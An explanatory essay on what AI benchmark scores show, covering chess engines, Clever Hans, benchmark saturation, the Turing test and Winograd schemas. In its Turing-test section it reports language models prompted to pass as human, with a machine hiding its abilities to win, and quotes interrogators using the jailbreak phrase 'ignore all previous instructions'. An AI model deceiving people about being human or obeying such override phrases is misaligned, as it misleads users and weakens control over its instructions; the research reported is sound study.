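# Why AI benchmark targets keep moving, and what test scores leave unknown about how models work

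## What a benchmark score measures, with chess as the example

A benchmark in artificial intelligence (AI) is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. People have also treated success on some benchmarks, and at some games, as evidence of intelligence, reasoning or understanding. Over several decades, AI systems have passed one such test after another. Each time, at least some observers concluded that the test had not shown what they expected, and proposed a different one. Critics call this moving the goalposts, or changing what counts as success after a system has met the original condition. Others reply that the old test was a poor measure. The dispute is at least as old as chess computers, and it returned in September 2026 over declarations of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the breadth of human ability.

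### Three claims behind one score

For most machine learning benchmarks, researchers collect examples and split them into a training set that a system learns from and a test set that they use to rank the results. MNIST, for example, is a collection of images of handwritten digits. The system names the digit in each test image, and its score is the percentage it gets right. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that current methods are about 99.87% accurate, and researchers now consider MNIST too easy to be useful.

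People use a number like that to support three different claims. The narrowest, about the items, is that the system gives the right answer for these images. A wider claim, about the ability, is that the system would do as well on other digits, written by other people with other pens. The most ambitious claim is about the process, meaning the steps or internal computation that produce the system's output. An example is the claim that the system recognises the shapes of the digits and does not rely on some accident of the scanning.

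A benchmark score is direct evidence only of how a system performed on the test items. Any broader claim also needs the premise that success on the benchmark justifies a conclusion about the broader capability. *The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) calls this premise the transferability assumption.

Psychologists have long distinguished performance, which is what a system does on a given test, from competence, the general ability behind it. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the ability its designers say it measures. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of a NeurIPS 2025 keynote, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives the example of analogies. A benchmark for analogical reasoning is valid to the extent that scores on it predict analogical reasoning elsewhere. A common threat to validity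 is the shortcut, a feature of the test items that lets a system answer correctly without the ability being tested.

Shortcuts make a system look better than it is, but tests can also underestimate a system. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs only because she does not understand the wording of the question. A language model can fail the same test because it cannot answer in the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers show that it tracks the belief. The textbook names two opposite biases: anthropomorphism, which is reading human traits into a machine too easily, and "anthropodenial", the primatologist Frans de Waal's term for dismissing an ability because the way it is achieved does not look human.

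### Hofstadter's prediction and Deep Blue

Chess once looked like a test with very good construct validity. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter speculated that programs might come to beat anyone at chess, but that they would not be only chess players: "They will be programs of general intelligence." Such a program would be as temperamental as a person, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and preferred to talk about poetry. Hofstadter inferred general intelligence from skill at chess because he could see only one kind of mind that would play that well.

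In February 1996, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue won the opening game of a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but lost the match. In May 1997 it won a second match by 3.5 to 2.5. According to Chabris in *Brave New Chess World*, this was the first match Kasparov had ever lost.

Deep Blue won by search. A search program lists the legal moves in a position, then the replies to each, then the replies to those, building a tree of possible continuations. An evaluation function scores each position at the end of a branch by how good it looks. The program passes these scores back up the tree, assuming each side picks its best move, and plays the move with the best guaranteed score.

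Exhaustive search is not feasible in chess. A position has roughly 30 legal moves, so looking six half-moves ahead means about 729 million final positions, and each further half-move multiplies the work by 30. Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second. At that speed, checking every line would take about four seconds for six half-moves and nearly an hour for eight. Pruning greatly reduces this work. Once the program finds a reply that makes a move worse than one it has already examined, it can skip the remaining replies without changing the result.

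"Brute force" is a fair but incomplete summary of the machine. Besides speed, Hoane and Hsu (2001), two of its builders, credit a strong emphasis on search extensions (following some lines deeper than others), a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games.

Deep Blue could generate an excellent next move, but it could do nothing else, even within chess. Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after the 1996 match, notes that the program could not answer the question "What is checkmate?" or work out whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

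Hofstadter had dropped the prediction more than a year before Kasparov's defeat. The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times story from February 1996, quotes him as saying, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He added that Kasparov might well be a deep thinker, but that a machine can play chess without deep thinking, much as an aircraft flies without flapping its wings. According to the story, a decade of progress in computer chess had persuaded him that the game ranked below music and literature, which needed a soul.

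Others in the same article drew different conclusions about Deep Blue. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and he admitted he had been wrong about the date and the role of brute force. He still called what Deep Blue did thinking, because the program could recognise useless lines and discard them. The philosopher John Searle compared Deep Blue to a pocket calculator and said that human intelligence required consciousness. The two agreed on what the machine had done at the board but disagreed about what such play had ever been evidence for.

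### Three routes to strong chess

Later programs made the question of how a program chooses its moves more pressing, because at least three quite different designs now produce strong play. The first, described above, is search with an evaluation function. Stockfish, the strongest engine in 2025 according to *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), still uses this design, although its evaluation now includes a small neural network.

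AlphaZero and its open-source successor Leela Chess Zero use a network to guide the search. The network learns from games that the program plays against itself. It produces a policy, which rates the moves worth trying, and a value, which estimates who is winning. The search focuses on the promising lines, so it can use hundreds of simulations per move, whereas Deep Blue examined hundreds of millions of positions a second.

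A third design drops the search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and ran Stockfish 16 for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. They trained a transformer, the type of network that underlies language models, to predict those estimates. To choose a move, their program gives the network the current position with each legal move in turn and plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. This takes about thirty passes through the network, one for each legal move, but the program never explores what could happen after that move.

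Other networks pick a move in one pass. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that one of them, the Leela network BT4, won all five games it played this way against a human rated above 2100.

The largest network that Ruoss and colleagues trained reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Memorised answers cannot explain much of this. Only 1.33% of the starting positions in their puzzle test appeared in the training data, and the network solved 95.4% of the puzzles. Their comparison with other programs includes these results:

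| Program | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | yes | 2935 | 100.0% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Transformer of Ruoss and colleagues | no | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy network alone | no | 2292 | 88.6% |
| AlphaZero, policy network alone | no | 1777 | 56.1% |

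AlphaZero, which uses search, and the transformer, which does not, differ by only 0.2 percentage points on the puzzles, so their scores don't show which one searches. In games between the programs, their ratings differ by 171 points, but that gap doesn't reveal why. Removing part of a program is more informative. AlphaZero's rating falls by almost 700 points when it plays with only its policy network. Ruoss and colleagues warn against reading too much into comparisons across programs, because the programs differ in training and in the input they receive. The transformer's rating also depends on its opponents, at 2895 against humans and 2299 against other programs.

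"Without search" describes the program around the network and leaves open what happens inside it. A network might pick good moves from patterns on the current board, such as a knight attacking two pieces, or it may have learned to compute something about future moves. Jenner and colleagues looked for the second possibility in Leela's policy network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They chose tactical puzzles that are hard to judge without considering what comes next. Their main method, activation patching, replaces the numbers the network has computed for one square of the board with numbers from a different run, then measures how far the correct move drops in the output. Patching the squares where pieces would land on later moves of the solution had an outsized effect, so the network was using information about those moves when it chose the current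 one.

The finding holds for certain positions, and follow-up work has qualified it. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) distinguishes the information a network contains from the information it uses. A probe, a small classifier trained on the network's internal numbers, could recover the opponent's coming moves even where patching did not show conclusively that this information affected the network's choice. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined puzzles on which the correct move keeps only a residual probability in the output, and concluded that learned priors can override the look-ahead. A chess network can therefore have the look-ahead mechanism and still play the wrong move, which is another example of the gap between competence and performance.

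### The AI effect

Hofstadter's change of mind is a standard example of the AI effect, in which people stop treating a problem as evidence of intelligence once a program solves it. The historian Pamela McCorduck described this as a recurring feature of the field in *Machines Who Think* (2004). She called it an "odd paradox", because other fields absorb the techniques that work and AI researchers keep only the unsolved problems. The roboticist Rodney Brooks observed in 2002 that once people understand how a system works, they regard it as "just computation".

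It is unreasonable to withdraw credit from a machine merely because it succeeded, but people may have a point if they withdraw it because they have learned how the machine succeeded, since the process can turn out to be much narrower than anyone assumed. Their reason cannot be that the process is "just computation", because every process in a computer is computation, and the objection would disqualify any machine that anyone came to understand.

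It also matters whether people change the test or the claim that the test was supposed to prove. Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster quoted in The Spokesman-Review, was changing the test when he asked what the "new arbitrary measure" would be now that chess was falling, and suggested the board game go or a tax form that gets past the auditors. Hofstadter changed the claim. His 1979 prediction amounted to saying that if a program can beat anyone at chess, it will be generally intelligent. Deep Blue came close to beating anyone at chess but showed no trace of general intelligence, which refuted that inference. Giving it up was therefore legitimate, even if it was also convenient.

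One way to judge a change of benchmark is to check whether the person making it can give a reason that doesn't depend on wanting a particular answer. Kalaitzidis proposes that a benchmark fails to test a capability if a system without the relevant mechanism can pass it. Davis's question about checkmate meets that standard for chess because anyone can use it to verify what the machine lacked. Searle's demand for consciousness does not, because no chess result could satisfy it or count against it. Hofstadter's retreat to music and literature is somewhere in between, because an examiner can't look for "a soul", but a machine might succeed at the activities he names.

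Not everyone was impressed by the quick dismissals of Deep Blue. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) recalls telling students only a year earlier that computers would need many years to challenge the best players. After the second match, McDermott remarked on how many people were rushing to assure the public that the machine was not actually intelligent.

### Clever Hans and the control experiment

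Psychologists have a much older case of a system that passed its tests by an unexpected process. Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany, answered questions by tapping a hoof. He did sums, read clocks, and identified playing cards and composers. He performed just as well when his trainer was away, which seemed to rule out the obvious suspicion that the trainer was signalling to him. An official study in 1904 found his abilities genuine, and many scientists accepted that he could think.

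In Mitchell's retelling, the psychologist Oscar Pfungst settled in 1907 whether the horse Hans could do arithmetic by varying what the questioner knew and what Hans could see. Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer, which ruled out arithmetic, since a horse that could calculate would have needed only the question. Hans also failed when he could not see the questioner's face, so the voice alone was not giving him the answer. Pfungst then tried to suppress his own expressions while asking, but Hans could still read them, so the cues were involuntary and nobody had to be committing fraud. Hans was watching for a slight change in the face of a person who knew when the tapping should stop.

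Hans really had given the right answers, but Pfungst showed that he hadn't worked them out by arithmetic, so there was no reason to expect correct answers when the questioner didn't know them. Harder sums would not have revealed this as long as the questioner knew the answer. Pfungst needed a test that would turn out differently depending on whether Hans was calculating or relying on the questioner.

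Mitchell thinks that AI evaluation needs more of this and proposes six principles, taken largely from research on animals and infants. Evaluators should be aware of their anthropomorphic biases. For example, what looks like a smile on a monkey is a sign of terror. They should also be sceptical of every hypothesis, including their own, and design control experiments to test the alternatives. Mitchell's example is a 2007 study in which infants reached for a puppet that had helped another puppet up a hill, apparently because they preferred helpers. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top only in the helping scenes. When the group moved the bouncing to the other scenes, the infants preferred the puppet from those scenes instead. The original study's first author responded with new experiments in 2015, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no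 significant preference for the helper.

Another principle is to vary the test in ways that shouldn't affect a system that has the ability. Mitchell and Martha Lewis did this with letter puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had matched or beaten people on these puzzles. Mitchell and Lewis changed the order of the alphabet or replaced letters with symbols. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models did substantially worse.

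Evaluators should also investigate mechanisms and distinguish performance from competence. The psychologist Jean Piaget observed that infants under about nine months do not search for hidden objects, and concluded that they do not know the objects still exist. Later researchers argued that the infants may know this but be unable to remember or coordinate the search.

The last principle is to study failures, which can be very revealing, and to publish negative results. In an experiment that van Duijn and colleagues summarise, GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the solution was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. The decoding rule was the same in both cases, so the model's answers depended partly on something besides the rule.

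### How often benchmarks saturate

Chess is one example of a pattern that is now routine. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks for language models. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest that the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnated.

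Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap, which gives a ratio R. The saturation index is exp(−R²), which is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise and near 0 when it is large. Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth 90% on a test of 10,000 questions. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions, here 100, as the effective size of the test, so that very large tests do not dominate the results. The standard error is then about 4 percentage points, R is about 0.5 and the index is 0.78, which they class as high. If the fifth model had scored 84%, the index would be about 0.05.

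Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those older than five, but the difference was not statistically significant.

"Nearly half" is a rough figure because the index depends heavily on the choice of effective test size. In the example above, using all 10,000 questions would reduce the index to almost zero. When Akhtar and colleagues tried that setting on their data, the ranking of the benchmarks barely changed, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same category. The index also uses the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so a benchmark on which all the top models do equally badly can count as highly saturated.

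Their most discussed finding is about secrecy. Many designers keep test questions private to prevent contamination, which occurs when test items or close copies appear in a model's training data. The preprint from February 2026 stated flatly that hiding test data "shows no protective effect", and the later conference version also found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks. But only eight of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Nor is it evidence that secrecy fails to prevent plain memorisation. Expert-written benchmarks held out better than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Larger tests also held out better, partly because of the formula, in which more questions mean less noise.

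When a valid benchmark is saturated, with scores clustered near the top, models may simply have mastered the task. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at the research organisation Epoch AI, argues that even a benchmark saturated on the day of its release is useful, because it shows where AI stands. He also points out that a carefully made benchmark can last. Models took about two years to saturate GPQA, a set of difficult science questions from late 2023, even though it predates current reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Burnham is fairly sure that models that do well on GPQA also do well on other questions of that kind. This supports a modest claim about their ability, but not the popular claim that they can do science at the level of a PhD.

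### Hardt's defence of benchmarks

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts most of the criticism of benchmarks but still defends them, calling them "the mistake that made machine learning". In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, he grants every criticism he lists, including that benchmarks encourage gaming, give a skewed picture of what models can do and transfer badly to the real world. Yet the field advanced mainly by competing on benchmarks. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives two examples of their influence. Poor results on a US defence agency's speech benchmark in 1987 helped cause a long slump in AI research, and a neural network's win on the image benchmark ImageNet in 2012 set off the revival.

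His explanation is that a model's accuracy on one set of images is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, even a similar one, but the ranking of the models stays much the same. To test this in an extreme case, researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as they could make it. They then trained the main models of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

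This argument supports using benchmarks to compare models. A stable ranking is good evidence that one model is better than another at something the datasets have in common. It doesn't show how good either model is or how either works, so Hardt's view of progress and Mitchell's view of construct validity can both be right.

Hardt also thinks that language models have weakened the old arrangement. They train on large parts of the internet, so evaluators do not know how much each model's training has prepared it for the test, and a worse model may score higher because it had more preparation. A partial remedy is to train every model on the same task-specific data just before the comparison. Benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking are also less stable, because adding a few weak models to the list can change the order at the top. As models overtake the people who grade them, evaluators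 have begun to use models as judges, which favour their own output. Statistical methods can correct for this with a limited number of human labels, but when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

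## From the Turing test to Winograd schemas

A chess program can show its skill only at chess. Nearly half a century before Deep Blue's victory, the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a broader test, a typed conversation about anything the questioner liked.

### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) raised the question "Can machines think?" Answering it would first require defining "machine" and "think". If the definitions followed ordinary usage, an opinion poll could settle the matter. Turing thought that absurd, so he replaced the question with a game whose outcome anyone could observe.

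In Turing's original game, an interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. In the version that became standard, the interrogator questions one human and one machine, and both try to pass as the human. The machine passes if the interrogator can't reliably tell them apart. The interrogator may ask for a sonnet, a chess move or a sum. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the respondent takes about thirty seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gives an answer that is off by 100.

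Turing thought that success in the game would be enough to credit a machine with thought, but not that it was necessary, because a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it would lose. He also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. This was a forecast and not part of the test, as *Who are you?* (2026) points out, but many people have since read it as a pass mark of 30% for the machine. The confusion mattered in 2014, when the chatbot Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled a third of its judges and the organisers announced that a computer had passed.

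### Block's machine

The interrogator in a Turing test sees only the answers. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that answers alone, however good, could never establish intelligence.

Block began by making the test harder. Human judges are too easy to fool, and his example is ELIZA, a program of about 200 lines that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. It looks for key words and returns stock responses, so a remark about a father might produce "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Judges can also be too strict, and reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical. Block therefore dropped the judge and considered a more demanding standard, the capacity to reply sensibly to anything that anyone might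 type. His argument against it has five steps:

1. People can type only so much in an hour, using a limited set of characters. The number of possible one-hour conversations is therefore finite, though enormous.
2. With enough time and money, a team of programmers could in principle list every conversation in which the machine's side is sensible throughout. Block imagines them giving the answers his Aunt Bertha would give.
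3. A very simple machine could store the list. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each new message it searches again, using the whole exchange so far.
4. This machine has a sensible reply to anything the interrogator can type within the hour.
5. The machine has no intelligence at all. In Block's words, it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

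So the capacity to reply sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence. Whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, a view Block calls psychologism. This view allows a machine to be intelligent without thinking as people do. Block would call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours, and he rules out only certain processes, such as looking up a stored conversation.

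Most of the philosophical dispute is about the fifth step. One objection is that every computer owes its abilities to its programmers, so the argument would rule out intelligence in any computer. Block replies that programmers might one day give a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, and that whatever it worked out using those methods would be its own achievement. But if the lookup machine makes a clever pun, one of its programmers has already thought of that pun for that point in the conversation.

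Another objection is that Block has merely changed the meaning of "intelligent", since people ordinarily judge intelligence by behaviour. He answers with a story about a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by copying each one's moves against the other. Anyone who found this out would stop crediting him with the play, without redefining any word.

In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005) disputes Block's conclusion. He agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, without any appeal to its inner process. Talk about current events is an obvious place to look for a difference between the machine and an intelligent speaker, because a recorded reply can't take account of this morning's news. Block had considered that case and thought it harmless to his argument, since an intelligent castaway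 wouldn't know the news either.

### The size of the table

The second and third steps need a great deal of storage. With a vocabulary of 10,000 (10⁴) words, a 500-word conversation has (10⁴)⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. The table would reach 10⁸⁰ entries, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, after only 20 words.

Most of those strings are gibberish, but excluding them still leaves far too many. Block discusses an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. A 500-word conversation has room for 25 such sentences, which gives 10³⁷⁵ combinations. The machine would have to handle even more than that, because the interrogator is free to type gibberish.

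Storing the conversations as a tree saves more space. The machine needs only one good reply to each message, so the tree branches only where the interrogator types. If the interrogator types half of the 500 words, the tree still has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ paths.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Can Machines Think?* (1985), considered this a decisive practical objection. Since nobody could build the machine, its mere possibility gives no reason to distrust the test when a real machine passes. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber developed the point in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). If a machine is small enough to fit in the universe, a long run of sensible answers to unpredictable questions is overwhelming evidence that it uses something far more compact than a table. The reasoning resembles an interactive proof in computer science, in which a sceptic becomes almost certain of a claim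 by asking random questions that a cheat would probably get wrong.

Block anticipated both replies. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a logically possible counterexample refutes such a claim even if it is physically impossible. Anyone who adds a condition about storage or search also concedes his main point, because that is a condition on what happens inside the machine. His answer works against people who define intelligence as the capacity to pass the test, but much less well against those who treat passing as evidence of intelligence, because a physically impossible counterexample doesn't weaken that evidence.

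Hector Levesque, a computer scientist, gave a cleaner example in *Is It Enough to Get the Behavior Right?* (2009), a reply to John Searle's Chinese Room. In Searle's thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following a rule book. Levesque replaced the conversation with addition. Suppose the man can't add, and people outside the room send him lists of twenty ten-digit numbers to sum. A book that listed the answers would need a row for every possible list. Each number can take 10¹⁰ values, so there would be (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ rows.

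A book explaining how to add would need only one page. It would tell the man to add the digits in the right-hand column, write down the last digit of the result, carry the rest and do the same in the next column to the left. Levesque argues that this is the only sort of book on adding that could exist, and that a man who had memorised and followed it would know how to add.

The example shows that behaviour can reveal a lot when there are enough possible questions. A table with one row for every atom in the universe would cover only one in 10¹²⁰ of the possible lists, so a few correct answers to randomly chosen lists would rule it out. Those answers would not show which compact method the man was using, because he would get the same totals whether he kept a running total, worked down the columns or added the numbers in batches. The same question arises with arithmetic circuits in real networks.

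Conversation is also a looser task than addition, because a sum has only one right answer, while many replies will do in a chat, including a joke or a change of subject. Block mentions a hybrid machine that is a more realistic threat to the Turing test than his table. It would combine a small stock of conversations with tricks like ELIZA's, and it would only have to do as well as an ordinary person who was bored and inattentive.

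### Language models in the imitation game

Language models certainly do not work like Block's machine. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹⁶ different four-word messages, about 25,000 for each parameter, so the model cannot store a separate reply to each one.

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, first released as a preprint in 2025, Jones and Bergen (2026) tested Llama and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the standard version of Turing's game. They recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each round, which lasted up to five minutes, an interrogator exchanged messages with a human and an AI system at the same time on a split screen, then had to say which was the human. Everyone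 played four rounds as interrogator and four as the human witness. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages.

Much of the earlier work used an easier version of the test, in which the interrogator talks to one partner and decides whether it is human. In one such study, according to *Who are you?*, interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 49.7% of the time with its best prompt, and judged real people to be human 66% of the time. With two partners, the interrogator can compare the machine with a person, and someone who can't tell them apart will pick the machine as the human half the time.

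Jones and Bergen gave the models one of two prompts. The basic one told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and supplied some background, including recent news. The persona prompt added instructions to behave like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The researchers had chosen this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. They also included ELIZA and an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, for comparison. These are the shares of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human:

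| AI system | Undergraduates | Prolific participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 did better than the people it was competing against. The case for Llama is less clear, because a rate near 50% means that interrogators failed to find a difference, and careless interrogators would fail too. ELIZA served as a check on this. Interrogators correctly chose the human over ELIZA in 77% of games, so they were paying at least some attention. But the undergraduates judged only 108 games with the Llama persona, which leaves a margin of error of about nine percentage points around the 45%, so they may have been able to spot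 Llama slightly more often than chance.

GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with the persona prompt and 36% without it, although the network was the same. Jones and Bergen argue that the prompt doesn't invalidate the pass, since every AI system needs some instructions and a model without any would admit to being an AI. But the prompt supplied part of what a test of intelligence might be expected to measure. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human witnesses, who were given no persona, might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old. An experiment could check this.

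Few interrogators asked the sort of question Turing had in mind. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, while 61% included small talk and 50% included questions about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. When interrogators explained their choices, they most often mentioned linguistic style (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%). They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, although few did either. It is unclear whether these tactics improved accuracy or whether better interrogators happened to use them.

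Interrogators were especially accurate when they judged a witness to be human because the witness didn't know something an AI would know. Some even judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test now measures humanlikeness more directly than intelligence, and that what it measures depends on what people expect of machines. To pass, a machine that can add instantly and correctly has to hide that ability, so answering slowly and inaccurately, like Turing's adder, would help.

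Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new Prolific participants and a fixed time of 15 minutes. They used GPT-5 with the same persona because GPT-4.5 was no longer available. Interrogators judged GPT-5 to be the human in 59% of games, Llama in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. The extra time helped them detect ELIZA, but they still could not identify the language models. Jones and Bergen still want tests that last for hours, with expert interrogators, rewards for accuracy and a chance to practise.

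Two smaller experiments used different rules. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a pass in Finnish. Its judges saw two answers to each question side by side and had to choose the human each time. Only 36 people completed the test, so it is modest evidence that the result holds outside English. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put 17 people and 19 language models into group discussions in which everyone was both judge and respondent. People and models left some recognisable traces, but participants sometimes mistook models for humans.

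GPT-4.5's two scores illustrate a problem with using the test to measure intelligence. A capable model can score low because it has the wrong manner, and slang can account for much of a high score. Levesque had already looked for a test that did not depend on winning over a judge.

### One word that changes the answer

Levesque proposed his alternative to the Turing test, the Winograd Schema Challenge, in 2010. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, several of whom helped to create the challenge, give its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022). Levesque wanted questions that people could answer without effort, that a computer could mark automatically and that a program couldn't dodge. He named them after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 doctoral thesis used the example "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Winograd paired it with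 a second version that replaces "feared" with "advocated".

In the first sentence "they" means the councilmen, and in the second it means the demonstrators, though the grammar is the same. To tell which is meant, a reader seems to need some knowledge of the world, for example that officials have a reason to refuse a permit if they fear violence or if the applicants advocate it. A Winograd schema is a pair like this, in which changing a word or two changes what the pronoun refers to. The program receives one sentence of the pair, chosen at random, and must pick which of the two nouns the pronoun refers to.

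The pairing blocks a large class of shortcuts. Suppose a program always chooses the noun nearest to the pronoun, or always chooses the subject of the sentence. Neither rule uses the word that changes, so the program will give the same answer to both sentences. Since the correct answers differ, it will get only one right. Over many schemas it will score 50%, the same as guessing. A program that relies on the general reputation of councilmen and demonstrators will do no better.

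The changed word can still give away the answer in a paired question, so Levesque added further conditions. He ruled out "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", with "carcinogenic" as the alternative, because pills can't be pregnant and women can't be carcinogenic. He also ruled out a sentence in which a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. He wanted the questions to be "Google-proof", so that counting words in a large collection of text wouldn't help.

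Good schemas were hard to write. Ernest Davis wrote most of the original collection in the summer of 2010, at about three an hour. He had to abandon many promising ideas because one of the two sentences sounded unnatural or contained an obvious clue. The standard set has only 273 sentences. In most studies of these and similar collections, people got between 90% and 96% right.

Several researchers doubted the challenge long before any program could meet it. Douglas Hofstadter, who had already given up his prediction about chess, wrote to Davis in February 2011 that the challenge would produce "new and ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no progress on understanding. Ed Hovy, another computer scientist, thought a smart graduate student could probably solve it with the right resources. In 2012 Craig Boutilier asked the designers whether they would be convinced of a system's intelligence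 if it succeeded. Because all three raised their objections before a program had succeeded, they can't be accused of moving the goalposts afterward.

### From 58% to 90%

The only public Winograd schema contest was held in 2016. Its qualifying round had 60 pronoun problems, mostly taken from published writing and without twin sentences. Six systems entered, and the best scored 58%. Most of the others contained hand-built knowledge that covered the published examples, but they did no better than chance on new ones.

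Progress came from language models, which had been trained on large amounts of text to predict words. One method replaces the pronoun with each noun and picks the version to which the model assigns the higher probability. For Levesque's best-known example, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", the program compares the probability of the sentence ending in "because the trophy is too large" with that of the sentence ending in "because the suitcase is too large". A model of this kind scored 63.7% on the 273 sentences in 2018.

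Researchers then began to fine-tune models, which means training an already trained model further on examples of a particular task. Kocijan and colleagues report scores of 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% in November. Kocijan achieved the first result as a graduate student, as Hovy had predicted. In 2020 GPT-3 scored 88.3% without fine-tuning, but its training text had included some of the test questions.

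### Controls on the Winograd result

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), who reported the 90.1% in *WinoGrande*, suspected that such scores overstated what models could do. They wanted a much larger and harder collection, so they paid online workers to write 77,000 questions in pairs. Three other people checked each question, and about 53,000 passed.

Sakaguchi and colleagues then removed questions with clues that human readers might miss. They fine-tuned a language model called RoBERTa on a small part of the data, then used it to turn each remaining question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. They trained 64 simple classifiers to guess the answers from these embeddings, each on a different random sample of 10,000 questions. If classifiers that hadn't trained on a question usually guessed it correctly, the question probably followed a pattern that ran through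 the dataset. The researchers discarded up to 500 of the most predictable questions, then repeated the process with new classifiers.

One discarded pair of sentences said that a monkey loved to play with balls but ignored blocks because he found "them" exciting in one version and dull in the other. A program can work out what "them" refers to by linking "exciting" with "loved" and "dull" with "ignored", without knowing anything about monkeys or toys. The filter left 12,282 questions. People got 94% of the test questions right, and the best models scored between 59.4% and 79.1%, depending on how many examples they had trained on.

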